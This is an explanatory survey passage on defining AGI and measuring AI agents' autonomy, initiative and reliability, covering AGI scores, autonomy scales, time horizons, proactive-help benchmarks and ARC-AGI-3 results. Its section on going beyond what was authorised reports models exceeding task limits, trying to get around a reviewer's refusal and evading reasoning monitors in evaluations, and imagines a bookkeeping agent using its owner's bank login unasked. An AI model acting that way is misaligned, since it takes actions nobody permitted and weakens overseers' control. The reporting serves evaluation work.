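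### Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) made a rival proposal that included scores. It defined AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by looking for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The list has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

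| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have overtaken both, so their totals mainly illustrate the method. Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning neither could keep what it learned from one occasion to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. A sum doesn't reflect that limit well, whereas using the lowest of the ten domain scores would give both models 0. Hendrycks and colleagues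 therefore recommend reporting the whole profile.

The list does not include initiative. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, and it means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, which someone else may have chosen. The ability closest to unprompted work is remembering a person's preferences and corrections and applying them "consistently and unprompted over time". A bookkeeping system with this ability would keep filing freight under its owner's preferred heading without being reminded, but it would still be following her instruction.

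The omission seems deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to a "Self-Sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and a "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research without human input. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A system could therefore score 100 on their AGI scale without ever starting a task on its own initiative.

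The theory they borrowed makes this almost unavoidable. It comes from tests in which an examiner assigns every task, so it could not cover what people do when nobody gives them one. This hardly matters for human beings, because adults who take an intelligence test already decide for themselves to do many things, but it matters for machines, whose ability to do the same is in doubt.

The two frameworks also disagree about tools, which affects how much direction a system appears to need. A harness can save a model's notes in a file and feed them back the next day. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its built-in tools, so a good notes file could raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept long transcripts and search tools as a substitute for memory, because they say these hide its absence. The owner who wants to stop repeating herself needs only notes that work. Hendrycks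 and colleagues expect such methods to fail on jobs that build up days or weeks of context, which can be tested.

In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistency among the unsolved problems, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). But by October he expected AGI within two to three years.

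### Minimal AGI and the Turing-AGI Test

Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis, prefers two thresholds. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later.

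Although Legg calls minimal AGI an agent, he defines it by the tasks it can do and doesn't say who assigns them. His proposed test might still test initiative. A system would have to pass a suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for something it couldn't do. One team could give it a month of bookkeeping that includes a duplicate payment and see whether it reports the error unprompted. The team would count silence as a failure only if it considered noticing such errors part of the task.

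In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which is much closer to a job. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with a web browser, video calls and other ordinary software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

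Keeping the job secret is an advantage over fixed tests, because developers can tune their models to a fixed test, even unintentionally. But several days of work in a call centre are evidence only that a system can do that job. Ng relies on the judge's freedom to choose any job, so the result is stronger evidence of generality if many judges choose different jobs.

The judge supplies the trigger, the task and the goal, and corrects the system through ongoing feedback. A system could therefore pass while needing as much supervision as a new employee. Several days of work still leave room for initiative, as real shifts would in Nilsson's employment test. For example, an operator who hears the same complaint from five callers in a morning might report that a product is faulty. Ng does not say whether the judge should give credit for this, and a judge who scored only the calls would miss it.

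### What correction does for reliability

Feedback matters so much because errors accumulate over a long job. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step ruins the result, then it completes n steps with probability:

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

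A system that gets 99% of steps right would do very well in an exam, but it would finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To keep the same chance of success on a job ten times as long, it must make about a tenth as many errors per step.

The formula assumes that errors occur at random, but in practice they often cluster, which raises the share of jobs completed. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on half of all ledgers and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but it now completes 57% of 100-step jobs because it never fails on the easy ledgers.

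The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the owner checks each step and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, the error rate falls from 1% of steps to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing a 100-step job correctly rises from 37% to 90%, even though the system itself is no better. If she goes away for a week, the chance falls back to 37% unless the system becomes ten times as accurate or learns to catch nine out of ten of its own mistakes. Requiring a system to work "without external direction" therefore raises the level of competence it needs, as well as specifying who is in charge.

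A system can reach a high completion rate more easily if it knows when to ask for help. Suppose it can identify the five steps in a hundred where it is least sure, those five contain nine-tenths of its errors, and the owner always answers correctly. It then finishes 90% of jobs, and the owner answers five questions instead of checking a hundred steps. This suggests that Morris and colleagues were right to insist on metacognition.

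Two sets of results from November 2026 show that a large gap remains between models' average and dependable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers every variant correctly on repeated tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent.

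Part of that fall comes from repetition, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

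Each question in that exam needs a single answer, so the results can't be used in the formula as an agent's success rate per step. *EverydayBench* (2026), which is closer to a job, tested 23 combinations of agent software and model on everyday digital work, such as comparing options or producing a document to order. A run passed only if it scored at least 85% overall and no part of the work fell below a minimum grade. The two best combinations, both running Anthropic models, passed 54.55% of the tasks, and only 32.3% of all 1,771 runs passed, although average quality was often high. More reasoning helped, with GPT-6 Sol rising from 30% at its lowest effort setting to 45% at its highest.

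People also make mistakes on long jobs, and many bookkeepers would fail a 100-step close if a single mistake ended it. They mostly finish because they notice that the totals don't match and go back. A fair comparison would therefore give people and machines the same long job and the same chances to check their work, then count the finished results.

Initiative raises the standard again, because most of what a system could look into is fine. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments a month and two of them are duplicates. A system that checks every payment unasked and misjudges 1% of them will raise about ten false alarms, so the owner reads twelve notes to find two real problems. After a few months she may stop reading them. If the system misjudges only 0.1%, she gets about three notes, two of them correct.

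## 2024 to 2026: measuring what agents do without being told

When Morris and colleagues published their autonomy levels in 2023, most people used a language model by typing a question and reading the answer. By 2025 companies were selling agents that edited files, ran commands and used websites for minutes or hours at a time. Researchers now had real agents to measure, and they proposed new scales to measure them.

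### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew four properties from them. Autonomy is the capacity to act "without external direction or control", wording close to the common definition of AGI. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They adapted their levels of autonomy from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles.

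| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that needs a longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into sub-goals | Several domains that need different abilities |
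| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many sub-goals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy also runs from 0 to 5. An agent that can only observe gets 0. Otherwise, the level works out as a score of 1 to 3 for the size of the agent's impact, plus 0 if it acts in a simulation, 1 if people must carry out its suggestions, or 2 if it acts on physical objects. This scale fits software agents badly. For example, a bookkeeping system that pays an invoice through the bank's website doesn't act on a physical object, but it also doesn't need a person to make the payment.

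The top level of goal complexity combines two very different abilities, generating one's own goals and interpreting vague instructions. The first is self-direction, while the second is something language models now do every day. Self-direction also need not involve complexity. For example, a clerk who quits his job to count pigeons has chosen a simple goal for himself.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy ratings depend little on who starts the work. They gave the Go program AlphaGo level 3, although people start and end its games, and a Waymo driverless car level 4, although a passenger chooses the destination. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could use tools, level 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and level 4 for goal complexity.

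### Feng and colleagues: what the user does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels therefore describe the user's role. The paper illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

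| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck, or for approval of a consequential action |
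| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Other papers also use the scale. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort a company's own agents by risk.

Even at Level 5, the work begins with a request. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues it, which may be another AI agent. No level describes an agent that comes up with the request itself. Their examples include a little initiative, but at the lowest level of autonomy rather than the highest. The Level 1 agent notices that the user has opened a search engine and suggests queries unasked, while the Level 5 agent only does the report it was assigned.

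Feng and colleagues also propose assisted evaluation, which determines an agent's level by how much help it needs to succeed. An examiner first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, the examiner adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with their argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Suppose a bookkeeping system asks its owner to approve 30 entries and would have got all 30 right without her. By their definition it has low autonomy, because its developers designed it to consult her. Yet in the assisted evaluation it would pass the first round and be rated Level 5, because the test measures how much autonomy a system could handle. A log of the questions it actually asks would measure how much autonomy it uses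 in practice.

### One coding agent on five scales

Lassiter and Bent compared the rival scales in September 2026. On all of them, autonomy comes in degrees and increases as people do less, but they differ in whether they measure the tasks the agent can do alone, the agent's role, or the user's role. Lassiter and Bent point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never specify what it takes to "master" a task, so two examiners could give the same agent different levels of generality.

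Their survey includes two more scales. One, from the OECD, concerns permission to act. The other, by Chiappetta and Mahari, rates "volition" from 0, for a system that depends entirely on prompts, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how far the results can differ. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Suppose a programmer tells it to fix a fault that makes the March totals wrong. Applying the published descriptions gives roughly these ratings:

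| Scale | User approves each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy (0–5) | 2 | 3 |
| Morris and colleagues (0–5) | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 1 to 3 | 3 or 4 |
| OECD (none, low, medium, high) | Low | Medium |
| Chiappetta and Mahari, volition (0–4) | 0 or 3 | 0 or 3 |

The OECD rating changes with the setting because the scale separates systems that wait for approval from those that act unless somebody stops them. The volition rating stays the same but is ambiguous. Claude Code does nothing until a prompt arrives, which suggests 0, and then launches multi-step plans by itself, which suggests 3. Morris and colleagues' scale has the same difficulty, since a person invokes the agent but the agent leads the work. A company that advertises a "Level 4 agent" tells its customers very little unless it also names the scale.

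### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the model from educational testing again, with difficulty measured by t, the time people need for the task. The logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from two to four. The steepness of the curve is k, and the AI system's ability is h, its time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

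A model with a horizon of five hours and a k of 0.6 would succeed on 65% of tasks that take people two and a half hours, 80% of one-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about a minute and a half. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the horizon as the length of task that AI can "reliably" complete, but a system that fails half the time on tasks of that length is not reliable in the ordinary sense.

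The trend is still steep. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, and that horizons have been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at nearly five hours. Three more doublings in the following year would take that to about 40 hours, though this is only an extrapolation.

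Later evidence from METR suggests that progress has sped up again. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

A time horizon is a good measure of autonomy, but like any capability test it cannot show initiative.

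### How long people let agents run

A horizon measures what a model can do in a test, while Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what people let it do. For Claude Code, the company timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the very longest turns changed much in length. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026 that figure had risen to more than 45 minutes, and it then fell slightly. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that models could already work more independently than people let them.

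That is plausible, but turn length is weak evidence for it, because turns also get shorter when the model is faster and longer when the job is harder. As Anthropic acknowledges, the difference between 45 minutes and METR's five hours doesn't measure unused autonomy, because METR's figure is the time a person would need.

Users' behaviour is more informative. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, while someone who has stopped doing so watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which alone would raise the number of interruptions.

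Anthropic used Claude to classify why users interrupted it and why it stopped on its own, based on 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Users were adding missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and changing the requirements in 5%. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests some ability to recognise uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may have asked unnecessary questions or asked at the wrong moments.

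In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics meant to let the public follow AI's part in building its successors.

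"Leads" is level 4 on a six-level automation scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution and put it into use, with nobody involved. More than 90% of the work measured was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

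So a person still supplied the goal in the work that Claude led. A researcher might write "find out why this training run is unstable", and Claude would plan the experiments, run them and report back. Claude had a great deal of autonomy, but the arrangement was the same as when the owner says "close the March accounts", except that few people can do the work.

The scale has no level for an agent that acts on its own initiative but still involves a person. An agent that noticed an unstable training run by itself, designed a fix and then waited for permission would go beyond level 4, because nobody prompted it, but fall short of level 5, because a person was involved. The same is true of the bookkeeping system that finds a double payment and sends a note. The 26% figure therefore does not measure how often Claude both found and solved the problem.

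The number is also uncertain. Anthropic derived it from internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. If people settled a project's direction in an unrecorded conversation, Claude's share would look larger than it was. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its metrics.

State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) discusses a June report in which Anthropic named choosing goals as an area where Claude still fell short. The Next Web describes an internal experiment on a smaller choice, which step to take next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% against a human researcher's choice in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a gain in judgement, but the sessions already had a purpose, and a human's choice is most likely to be poor at difficult points.

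### Timers, events and standing orders

The agents that look most independent in usage data are often ones that no user is talking to. A timer may start them, as with OpenClaw's half-hourly check. Alternatively, other software may watch for an event, such as a new email or a payment, and then call the model with the details in its prompt.

In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine system checks on a timer averaged 8.0, one of the highest scores for any group of actions. Watching email and alerting people to urgent messages averaged 7.5. These scores are high largely because no person is present when the agent acts.

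Does a scheduled start count as initiative, or as direction given in advance? Three versions of the bookkeeping system help to separate the cases:

1. Every night it runs with the instruction "look for duplicate payments".
2. Whenever a payment leaves the bank, it runs with the instruction "match this to an invoice".
3. Every night it runs with the instruction "keep these books accurate". One night it finds that a supplier's bank details changed the day before a large payment, and it warns the owner.

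The first two are standing orders, because the owner chose the work and the timer or the payment only triggered it. In the third case, the owner set the goal and the time but not the task, and she may never have thought about changed bank details.

Whether an agent shows initiative depends less on where the trigger came from than on how much of the task its instructions had already settled. A security guard starts at ten because the rota says so, but an employer would still credit him with initiative for reporting a smell of gas that his instructions did not mention. The third instruction could be read as covering everything that might be wrong with the books, which would mean the owner did ask for the warning. By that reasoning, though, employees could hardly ever show initiative, since most have a general duty to look after their employer's interests.

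An examiner could test this by keeping the nightly instruction the same and planting different problems in the ledger, including kinds that the instruction doesn't mention. A system shows initiative if it catches those too when they matter to the goal, whereas a system that catches only the kinds mentioned is carrying out orders on a schedule.

A harness can also let the model schedule its own next run. If the bank has promised an answer by Thursday, the model might schedule a run for Thursday afternoon. It then chooses the time as well as the task, although a person still started the first run in the series. Agents that receive no task are different because nobody has given them a goal to work toward.

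### Needless interruptions and missed chances

An agent can take too much initiative or too little, so a benchmark of proactive help has to count both errors. ProactiveBench, published by Yaxi Lu and colleagues in 2024, gives a model a record of events on a user's computer, and the model either proposes a task or stays silent. A second model, trained on people's judgements, then estimates whether the user would accept. The possible outcomes are a welcome offer, an unneeded offer, a missed chance to help and a correct silence.

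Simple accuracy is a bad way to score this, because most moments call for silence. Benchmarks use precision, the share of offers that were welcome, and recall, the share of chances that the system took. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an owner would welcome help at 10 of 100 moments in her working day. A silent system never offers any. A cautious one makes 5 offers, 4 of them welcome. An eager one makes 30 offers, 9 of them welcome. The last two columns are based on each missed chance costing her $20 and each needless interruption costing her either $1 or $10.

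| System | Needless offers | Missed chances | Accuracy | F1 | Cost at $1 | Cost at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0 | $200 | $200 |
| Cautious | 1 | 6 | 93% | 0.53 | $121 | $130 |
| Eager | 21 | 1 | 78% | 0.45 | $41 | $230 |

The silent system has higher accuracy than the eager one even though it never acts. F1 corrects for this, and the cautious system scores highest on it. But the user is much better off with the eager system if interruptions barely disrupt her, and better off with the silent system than the eager one if they are very disruptive. No single score can settle how much initiative is right, because that depends on what the user was doing when the message arrived.

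Developers can also make interruptions less disruptive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 model of that name can ask the user a question in Codex and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits on decisions with serious consequences.

Tests built like ProactiveBench are also limited because they make deciding whether to offer help an assigned task. The test program calls the model at every event and has it make that decision. The results show how well a model judges when help is welcome, but they are weaker evidence of whether the same model would stop to mention a problem when it is halfway through the March accounts.

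### Going beyond what was authorised

A system can also show initiative by doing something it has no permission to do. Suppose the bookkeeping system finds the double payment and, instead of writing to the owner, logs in to the bank with her password and recalls the money. Nobody asked for this, and it serves her goal of accurate books, but it is still wrong because recalling payments was not the system's decision.

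In a more serious setting, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks with a defined target and recorded how often they went beyond it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. In a separate set of computer tasks, chosen because they tend to provoke bad behaviour, the rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 22% to 2.4%.

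These are large improvements, and they count against the idea that more capable agents must overstep more. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and a result of zero is weaker evidence when there are fewer runs. With no failures in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about one overstep a month for an agent facing one such task a day. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so an overstep might be harder to catch.

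Codex has an automatic reviewer that can refuse an action. When OpenAI tested whether models would try to get around a refusal, Sol tried only 0.29% of the time and Astra never did. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but Sol evidently obeyed explicit refusals far more reliably than it stayed within the limits of its assignment. Initiative depends on those assignment limits, because an agent that finds its own work will keep meeting situations that nobody has ruled on.

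Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, even this low rate meant over 21,000 blocked actions, though some may have been harmless.

A score of zero for overstepping does not show good judgement about initiative, because a system that never does anything extra would get the same score. An examiner could test for both useful initiative and overstepping with one ledger that contains a double payment the system may report and a bank login it could use but is not permitted to. The system passes if it reports the double payment and does not use the login.

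## March to September 2026: a test that withholds the goal

Tests of AI agents normally state the agent's goal, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not. It puts a system into an unfamiliar video game without instructions, and the system has to work out both what counts as winning and how to win. The designers describe this partly as a test of setting goals, which would make it relevant to self-direction as well as competence.

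### Intelligence as efficient learning

The benchmark is based on a definition by François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. In 2019 he proposed that general intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs any particular task. Suppose two clerks both file 95 of every 100 invoices correctly, but one needed 10,000 practice invoices to reach that accuracy and the other needed 20. A test of task competence would rank them equally, but Chollet's measure would rank the second clerk much higher.

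The distinction matters for machines because developers can get a high score on one task by giving a system enough practice. A Go program can beat every human after playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime, yet still be unable to learn another board game from a short explanation. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) extends Chollet's idea to AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

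Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. Solvers need only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires longer chains of reasoning. People took about five minutes on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1.

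Both tests eventually became vulnerable to a subtler kind of memorising. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers with a program, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After the model has trained on millions of these, few puzzles on the real test are truly new to it. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers without explaining which colour each number stood for, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how well their training covered a subject.

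A static puzzle also presents all its information at once, so the solver never has to decide where to look for more, as a bookkeeper does when a receipt is missing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists exploration, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities that interactive games can test. Goal acquisition means setting intermediate goals even when the ultimate goal is unknown.

### Playing the game

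ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers excluded words, numbers, recognisable pictures, and conventions such as green for "go".

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To prevent wins by luck, the designers had a program make a million random moves in each game, and required that it never win a level beyond the first. The model gets instructions for submitting a move, but the only information it gets about the game is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

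One of the public games, cd82, has six levels. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes its main mechanics, which involve a container, some paint and a picture to copy. A first-time player's run might go like this:

1. The first screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. Nothing explains either of them.
2. The player tries the keys one at a time. One key turns the container, and another pours paint out of it.
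3. The player turns the container and pours again. This time the paint lands on a different side, so turning the container controls where the paint goes.
4. The player looks at the picture in the corner again and guesses that the aim is to reproduce it.
5. The player lines up the container, pours, and repeats this until the painting matches the picture. The next level appears, which is the first confirmation that the guess was right.
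6. The player uses the same discoveries, and any new ones, to get through the remaining levels. The game is won when the sixth is complete.

ARC Prize calls these activities exploration (step 2), modelling (step 3), goal-setting (step 4), and planning and execution (step 5). Of the 11 people who tried cd82 in ARC Prize's tests, eight completed all six levels and two never got past level 2.

Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, failed at this game. It found the key that turns the container by its fourth move and the key that pours paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy the picture. In another game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suspected that it was playing Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and a paddle, and wasted its moves on that theory. Both models could identify a key's effect but had much more trouble working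 out how it helped them reach the goal.

### Scoring by the number of moves

A level's score compares the number of moves the AI system made, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

The square penalises trial and error. A system that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1% for the level, not 10%. The upper limit of 115% gives some credit for beating people without letting one lucky shortcut distort the result. (The formula printed in the paper squares the limit too, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.)

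Within a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The final score is the average over all games. Here are two systems playing an imaginary game with only three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | A's moves | A's score | B's moves | B's score |
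|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 8 | 115% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 60 | 25% |
| Whole game | 6 | | | 25% | | 65% |

A completes two of the three levels but gets only a quarter of the marks, because it is slow on level 2 and the hardest level counts most. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. This has little effect on the model's score, since it could not have scored more than 4% on that level.

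According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline was at first the second-best player on each level. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player, partly to reduce the effect of luck. But the median includes only people who completed the level, and many did not. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only two of 12 players beat the game sp80. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people beat each one. A system that scores 100% therefore does considerably better than a typical member of the public would.

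### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 got 0.10%. Researchers at Duke University built special software, called a harness, after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

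Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. In late July Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

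Other companies soon caught up. The table combines the scores above with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Best score with another setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By August | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
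| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models remain far behind. In October Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. But specialised systems can do well with limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a contest for open-source programs that run without internet access, with a score of 72.56%. Nobody won the $700,000 prize for a score of 100%.

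At maximum effort, with its reasoning kept between requests, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from machines, because it thought even an AI system that won a game might need much more exploration than a person. It now sees something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do.

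Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves to make. In a separate test that let it run its own programs, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had failed to do something similar with the paint and the picture.

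However, the score counts only moves, not the thinking between them, and Astra did a lot of thinking. Its run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. So Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but at about 24 times the price. Whether it learned "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether experience or money is the scarce resource. For a business that wants its accounts done, it is usually money. Chollet's definition is mainly about experience, and by that standard Astra did better than people on these games.

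### What the harness kept

Each move in ARC-AGI-3 requires at least one new call to the model, so the harness determines what information from earlier moves the model can still use.

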